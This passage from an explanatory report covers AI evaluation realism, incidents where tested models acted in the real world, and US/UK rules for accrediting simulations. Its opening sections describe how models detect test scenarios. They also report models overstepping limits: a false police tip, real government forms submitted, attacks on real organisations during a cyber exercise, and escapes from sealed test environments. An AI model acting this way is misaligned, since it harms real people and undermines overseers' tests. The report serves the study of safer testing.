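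- **Invented agencies.** A model that has learned the names of real departments may notice that the one in the scenario doesn't exist, or that its address and forms don't match any known office.
- **Convenient temptations.** A password for restricted files is unlikely to be lying in the one folder the model has to open.
- **Implausible replies from tools.** If a simulated database never times out and has no records beyond those in the task, the model can discover this with a few ordinary searches.

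Testers can find out what makes a scenario look simulated by changing the task and its environment separately. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) collected transcripts of AISI staff using a coding assistant, so that researchers could separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If a model becomes suspicious when given a real task in a test environment, rewriting the task will not help.

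More realistic simulated tools can make a simulation much harder to detect. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the replies that a coding agent would get from its tools, then showed a second model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated. With a basic imitation, the second model mistook the simulated transcript for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator also had the original transcript, a copy of the code from the transcript's date, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. They had tuned the imitation against this judge, GPT-5.4, so a more capable model might still tell the difference.

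### When a test reaches the real world

A test can also fail in the opposite direction, when an action meant for the test affects real people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several such cases, some on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders and submitted a tip. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the tip claimed the sender had seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions prohibited it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms.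 Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes Claude was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone.

The tip never reached investigators, and police found it marked as spam in the website's records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). But Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police department called the delay "unacceptable", Khaleej Times reported in *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

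In other cases, the practice version was too close to the real thing. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several forms because it expected one more confirmation page. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, so testers could have prevented some by first checking that the task had a permitted solution.

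Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but it has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. Its new safeguards blocked every reported case in tests, which is encouraging but limited evidence because the company already knew about those cases.

A more serious incident happened at AISI in July, during a cybersecurity exercise for Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

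Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in a sealed simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. This is the reverse of evaluation awareness and arguably more dangerous, since a model that wrongly believes nothing is real has less reason to be careful. The mistaken belief does not fully explain the behaviour, however, because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the scenario is a simulation.

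### The 1979 air-defence alert

Exercise data caused real actions long before language models existed. On 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario was mistaken for a real attack after it spread beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command. US air-defence aircraft took off in response. According to a US diplomatic account from the time, cited in Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, built-in checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes. The aircraft, none of which carried nuclear weapons, returned to base, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status.

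In 1979 people acted on false information that had escaped from an exercise, whereas in Philadelphia the AI itself acted outside the test. Checks by the recipients limited the harm in both cases. The air-defence staff had a reason to verify the warning at once, but nobody was looking for a false murder tip from an AI company. An agency cannot count on recipients to notice that a message came from a test, especially if it looks like the ones they receive every day.

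AI could make a repeat of the 1979 mistake harder to spot. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical exercise in which one AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to recommend a response. If the exercise label is lost along the way, an officer sees three reports that agree, all based on the same invented strike.

### Separating tests from live systems without giving them away

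The most direct safeguard is to isolate the test system, so that it has no connection through which it could affect a live one. This can make a scenario less realistic. AISI explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident, it tightened that access, began monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. Monitoring matters because a leak can go unnoticed for months. When Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests in July, the earliest incidents it found dated from April.

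Simulated tools can restore much of the lost realism. In the OpenAI method, the model under test receives replies from simulated tools and never acts on a live service. Anthropic used another approach in a test described in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). It placed the test environment inside a second, sealed one, so that a model that leaves the first is still inside the test.

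Test data has to stay labeled through every copy, summary and export. The systems that receive the data need the label, but it reveals the test if the model can read it. To avoid this, a benefits office could reserve a range of claim numbers for tests that look ordinary to the model, and program its payment system to reject them. The office's software would also have to label whatever the model writes, since the model would not know to do so.

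Test credentials, the passwords and access keys that the model uses, should work only for the actions the test requires and expire when the test ends. These limits reduce realism only slightly, because a restricted key can look just like an ordinary one until the model tries something forbidden. Even then, a plausible error message can keep the refusal from revealing the test.

Instructions also help, but they cannot replace these restrictions. In Anthropic's sealed test, recent Claude models looked or went outside the first environment in 21 to 32% of runs. When the instructions described the environment and its rules, the rate was about 2% or less. At 2%, that would still happen in about 20 of every 1,000 runs. Eurasia Review recommends testing the boundary before relying on it, for instance by removing an exercise label or sending a simulated order towards a protected live service, then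 recording what the controls block and how quickly staff regain control.

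## When do governments accept simulated results as evidence?

An agency that has run a realistic, safely isolated test still has to decide whether the results can count towards approval. The US Department of Defense has written rules for this decision. Its Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing, which checks whether new weapons work for their users in realistic conditions. On 9 December 2024, the office issued two manuals: *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which covers operational tests of AI, and *DoD Manual 5000.102*, which covers simulations that replace live tests. The department has since renamed itself the Department of War, and its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed both manuals without changes in July 2026.

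### Rules for test data

Manual 5000.101 divides data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and adjust its settings with the second. They share the third with government testers, so that both sides measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth, called the independent test set, away from the developers. It must contain no examples from the other three, represent real operations, and include conditions missing from the training data. It can also include faulty inputs.

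The manual sets no minimum share of real data for the independent test set, so the set could be entirely synthetic, but the test plan has to identify which data are real and which are synthetic. Suppose a detector finds 95% of the vehicles in 900 synthetic images and 45% of those in 100 real ones, with one vehicle in each image. Its overall score is 90%, which looks good only because most of the images are synthetic. The manual does not explicitly require testers to report the real and synthetic scores separately, but a reader who knows which images are real can ask for both.

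Synthetic test data also depend on the simulator that produced them. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing AI therefore calls for validating and accrediting any simulation that generates synthetic data or imitates the system or its surroundings.

Manual 5000.101 does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or to generative AI. DOT&E intends to add them once it has mature procedures for testing them. The exclusion covers many of the systems that are hardest to test, including agents that learn to fight in a simulator and language models used to advise military planners. Manual 5000.102 has no such exclusion, so a simulation used to test these systems still needs accreditation if its results replace required live data. But testers of these systems have no equivalent rules on which scenarios to withhold from developers.

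### What accreditation requires

Accreditation is an official decision that a simulation may be used for a stated purpose. Under Manual 5000.102, the armed services' operational test agencies accredit simulations for operational tests. Separate organisations accredit them for live fire tests, which examine how well a weapon survives attacks and destroys its targets.

The manual covers simulated results that go on the official record in place of required live data. A developer who is only looking for faults to repair does not need accreditation under it, but an army that wants to report a failure rate from the same simulator has to meet the manual's requirements:

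- The test agency sets the acceptance criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate.
- Nobody may validate the simulation with the data used to build or adjust it.
- The validation report has to estimate the uncertainty in numbers.
- A simulation that passed for one purpose needs a new review before the agency uses it for another.

The uncertainty estimate has to cover random error and also systematic error, which does not shrink with more trials. If testers cannot measure the systematic error, the manual lets them estimate it roughly from educated guesses. This is better than leaving the error out, but readers should not mistake the result for a measurement.

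### Taking a vehicle detector through the process

Suppose an army wants to use simulation to test a drone's vehicle detector in more dusty scenes than it could film. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) recommends a nine-step process that begins with a written statement of the intended use. In this case, the intended use is to estimate the share of vehicles that the detector finds by day, at distances of 1 to 3 km, in clear air and in dust.

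The test agency then lists the conditions that could affect the result, such as distance, dust and vehicle type. It decides to accept the simulator only if it is 95% confident that the simulated detection rate is within 10 percentage points of the live rate, both in clear air and in dust. To get enough precision, it plans 200 live sightings for each comparison. It runs the simulator enough times to make the simulator's random error negligible.

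The team records the simulator's predictions before each live test. Suppose the results are:

| Test | Predicted detection rate | Live detection rate | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, first round | 90% | 89% | 1 point (−3 to 5) |
| Dust, first round | 80% | 62% | 18 points (11 to 25) |
| Dust, second round | 66% | 64% | 2 points (−5 to 9) |

The simulator passes in clear air but fails in dust. The engineers find that their simulated dust hangs evenly, while real vehicles raise a thick plume behind them. They add plumes and adjust them until the simulator also gives 62%. Under the manual, this match does not count as validation, because they fitted the simulator to those 200 sightings.

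The team therefore predicts the result of a second live test, with different vehicles on different tracks. The simulated rate is now 2 points too high, and the whole interval is within the 10-point limit. Once the agency has checked that the new plumes have not changed the results in clear air, it can accredit the simulator for the stated use. It can still use the live trials to correct the simulated failure rate for the remaining difference.

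A small live test could have missed the original error. Suppose the first round had included only ten dusty sightings and the detector had found the vehicle in six of them. A detector with a true rate of 80% would find six or fewer out of ten about 12% of the time, so a standard statistical test would show no significant difference from the prediction. The agency might then have accepted a simulator that was wrong by 18 points. Manual 5000.102 therefore requires testers to calculate in advance how much live data they need, and the simulation guidebook advises them not to base the decision on a significance test alone.

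The agency also has to estimate the systematic error. If the instrument that measured the dust could be wrong by 10%, the team can repeat the simulation with 10% more and 10% less dust. If the detection rate falls to 60% with more dust and rises to 71% with less, the agency should report that range alongside the random error.

### Conditions without live data

Suppose the army also wants results for night flights, but its test range closes at dusk. Manual 5000.102 lets testers look for indirect evidence. They can compare the simulator with a more detailed one, ask experts to review it, or test how much its results depend on uncertain assumptions. They can also validate parts separately, for example by testing the infrared camera in a laboratory. They can sometimes use a well-established physical law to extend live results to new conditions.

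Even then, the manual states that missing live data may prevent an agency from accrediting a simulation for the conditions in question. The AI guidebook explains that statistical methods can extend a small set of live data, but they cannot validate a simulation where live data are absent and the system's behaviour may change abruptly. A detector's performance can change this way, as in the earlier example where detection dropped sharply beyond 2 km. A simulator that is accurate up to 3 km could therefore be badly wrong at 4 km.

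The rule is strictest for the rare and dangerous situations that make simulation attractive. An agency can still use an unaccredited simulator to look for failures in those situations, and it can report what it finds and explain the simulator's limitations without offering an estimated failure rate in place of live evidence.

### Civilian rules

Civilian rules are less specific about simulation. In April 2025, the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21, which directs US federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. According to National Law Review, this means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before deployment and assess their likely impact.

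Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* says the tests are meant to simulate expected real-world outcomes. An agency could do this with old case files, synthetic records or a small pilot. The memorandum has no equivalent of accreditation, so an agency can test on simulated claimants without a separate official decision that they resemble real ones.

The memorandum is stricter about openness. Agencies had 365 days to document compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. An agency that exempts a high-impact system from a requirement must report the waiver to OMB and disclose it to the public. A claimant's lawyer or a journalist can then ask why the agency skipped a test. However, the memorandum is addressed to federal agencies, and state governments run much of the US benefits system, including the SNAP software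 described earlier.

The UK government's cross-government testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, covers a wider range of systems than Manual 5000.101, including generative AI and agents that act on their own. It sets a minimum baseline that departments can adapt, rather than "a checklist or a rigid standard". It calls for more testing where the possible harm is greater, so a system that makes legal decisions about people would need far more than one that corrects spelling. It mentions synthetic data as a way to cover a rare but critical scenario missing from a dataset.

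| | US defence manuals | US memorandum M-25-21 | UK framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Mainly supervised learning | High-impact AI in federal agencies | AI across the public sector, including generative AI |
| Approach to simulation | Accreditation for a stated use | Tests should simulate expected real-world outcomes | Departments choose methods in proportion to risk |
| Flexibility | DOT&E can approve waivers for programmes it oversees | Agencies must report and publish waivers | Departments can adapt the framework |

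A flexible framework suits departments whose systems range from spelling tools to fraud detectors, but a department under pressure to launch can decide for itself that a convenient simulation is good enough. The framework could prevent this by adopting the defence practice of setting a limit on error in advance. For example, in the earlier study of airline and retail customers, the simulator with the largest overestimate put an AI agent's success rate about 14 points too high. A 10-point limit would have ruled out using it to estimate that rate.

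### Do testers follow the rules?

DOT&E has enforced its requirements for simulation at least twice recently. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that the office approved 115 test plans and overall test strategies in the year to September 2025 and refused two. In both refusals, the programme lacked the resources to validate its simulations. The office attached conditions to many of its approvals, often about plans for validating simulations, so the low number of refusals does not mean that the other plans were sound.

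Carrying out an approved plan is harder. DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Poor simulation was one of several reasons for the ten shortfalls, along with too little data, unrealistic test ranges and equipment that differed from what troops would receive. In ten of its reports that year, the office lacked enough data to assess the system fully.

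Validation is difficult partly because testers need to simulate the enemy as well as their own equipment. DOT&E reports that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the United States can produce validated, detailed simulations of them. Recent programmes to protect ships by jamming or deceiving enemy radar had only two validated threat models for their operational tests.

The simulation also has to include the system's actual software. The AI guidebook warns that a simulation may miss important failures unless that software runs on its intended processors. To run the software, the government must buy the rights to it and employ people who can keep it working as the contractor changes it. A programme that doesn't include these rights in its contract may be unable to get them later at a reasonable price.

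### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

DOT&E now has far fewer people to check this work. On 27 May 2025 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to reduce its workforce and eliminate any functions that were redundant or that the law did not require. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that DOT&E had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026.

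The number of programmes on its oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the office merged some entries. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that other programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled them or the office decided they no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, there were about 3.8 programmes for each civilian position in January 2026, compared with about 3.0 before the cuts. These ratios exclude military staff and count administrators as well as experts.

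Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They warned that weapons could reach troops with unrecorded shortcomings. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

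Much of this evidence comes from people who had taken on departed colleagues' work, and it describes a risk, not a count of faulty weapons. DOT&E judged 62% of tests adequate in fiscal year 2025, similar to the average for the previous nine years. This is weak reassurance, because the cuts came only four months before that year ended and an office with fewer experts may notice fewer problems.

DOT&E reviews the validation plans of programmes on the oversight list and must approve any waiver from accreditation. For other programmes, a service's own test agency can accredit a simulation without this review. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal year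 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of this route.

### Faster fielding and independent testing

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay is also dangerous, because opponents keep improving their weapons while the United States tests its own. Carroll Quade, then performing the duties of DOT&E's director, wrote in the office's annual report that current threats require testing that is both rapid and rigorous. The office wants contractors, developers and operational testers to plan tests together and share the data, instead of each testing the same system in turn. Problems found early are much cheaper and easier to fix. DOT&E also plans to build diagnostic tools into software to find faults sooner.

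These plans could change the rules, as the office intends to overhaul its testing policies and manuals. The office argues for speed but still calls for rigorous and continuous validation of simulations.

Supporters of independent testing reply that the people responsible for delivering a weapon on time should not be the only ones who judge whether it works. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to give lawmakers a separate assessment. The signatories of an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) argue that the staff cuts endanger service members and waste public money, and they object to the removal of DOT&E's annual reports from its website. DOT&E staff told GAO they feared that the armed services might choose the fast-track route to avoid certain operational and live fire tests.

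DOT&E's own results support the case for a separate check. In fiscal year 2025 it was able to judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems that had already been through years of development, and found four effective, four partly effective and three ineffective. These were major or closely watched programmes, so the proportions may not apply to all new weapons.

The right balance depends partly on how much harm a failure would do. If a cheap scouting drone fails, the army loses a drone and learns something, so early use may be the quickest way to improve the drone. But an error in a system that selects targets can kill people before anyone discovers it.

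Sharing test data can save time without giving up independence if testers hold some of the data back. In the vehicle example, the contractor used the first 200 dusty sightings to repair the simulator, and the test agency used the next 200 to check the repair. If the agency had given the contractor all 400 at once, the simulator might have improved faster. But under Manual 5000.102, the agency could not have used any of them to validate it, and the army would have needed another live test before it could accredit the simulator.
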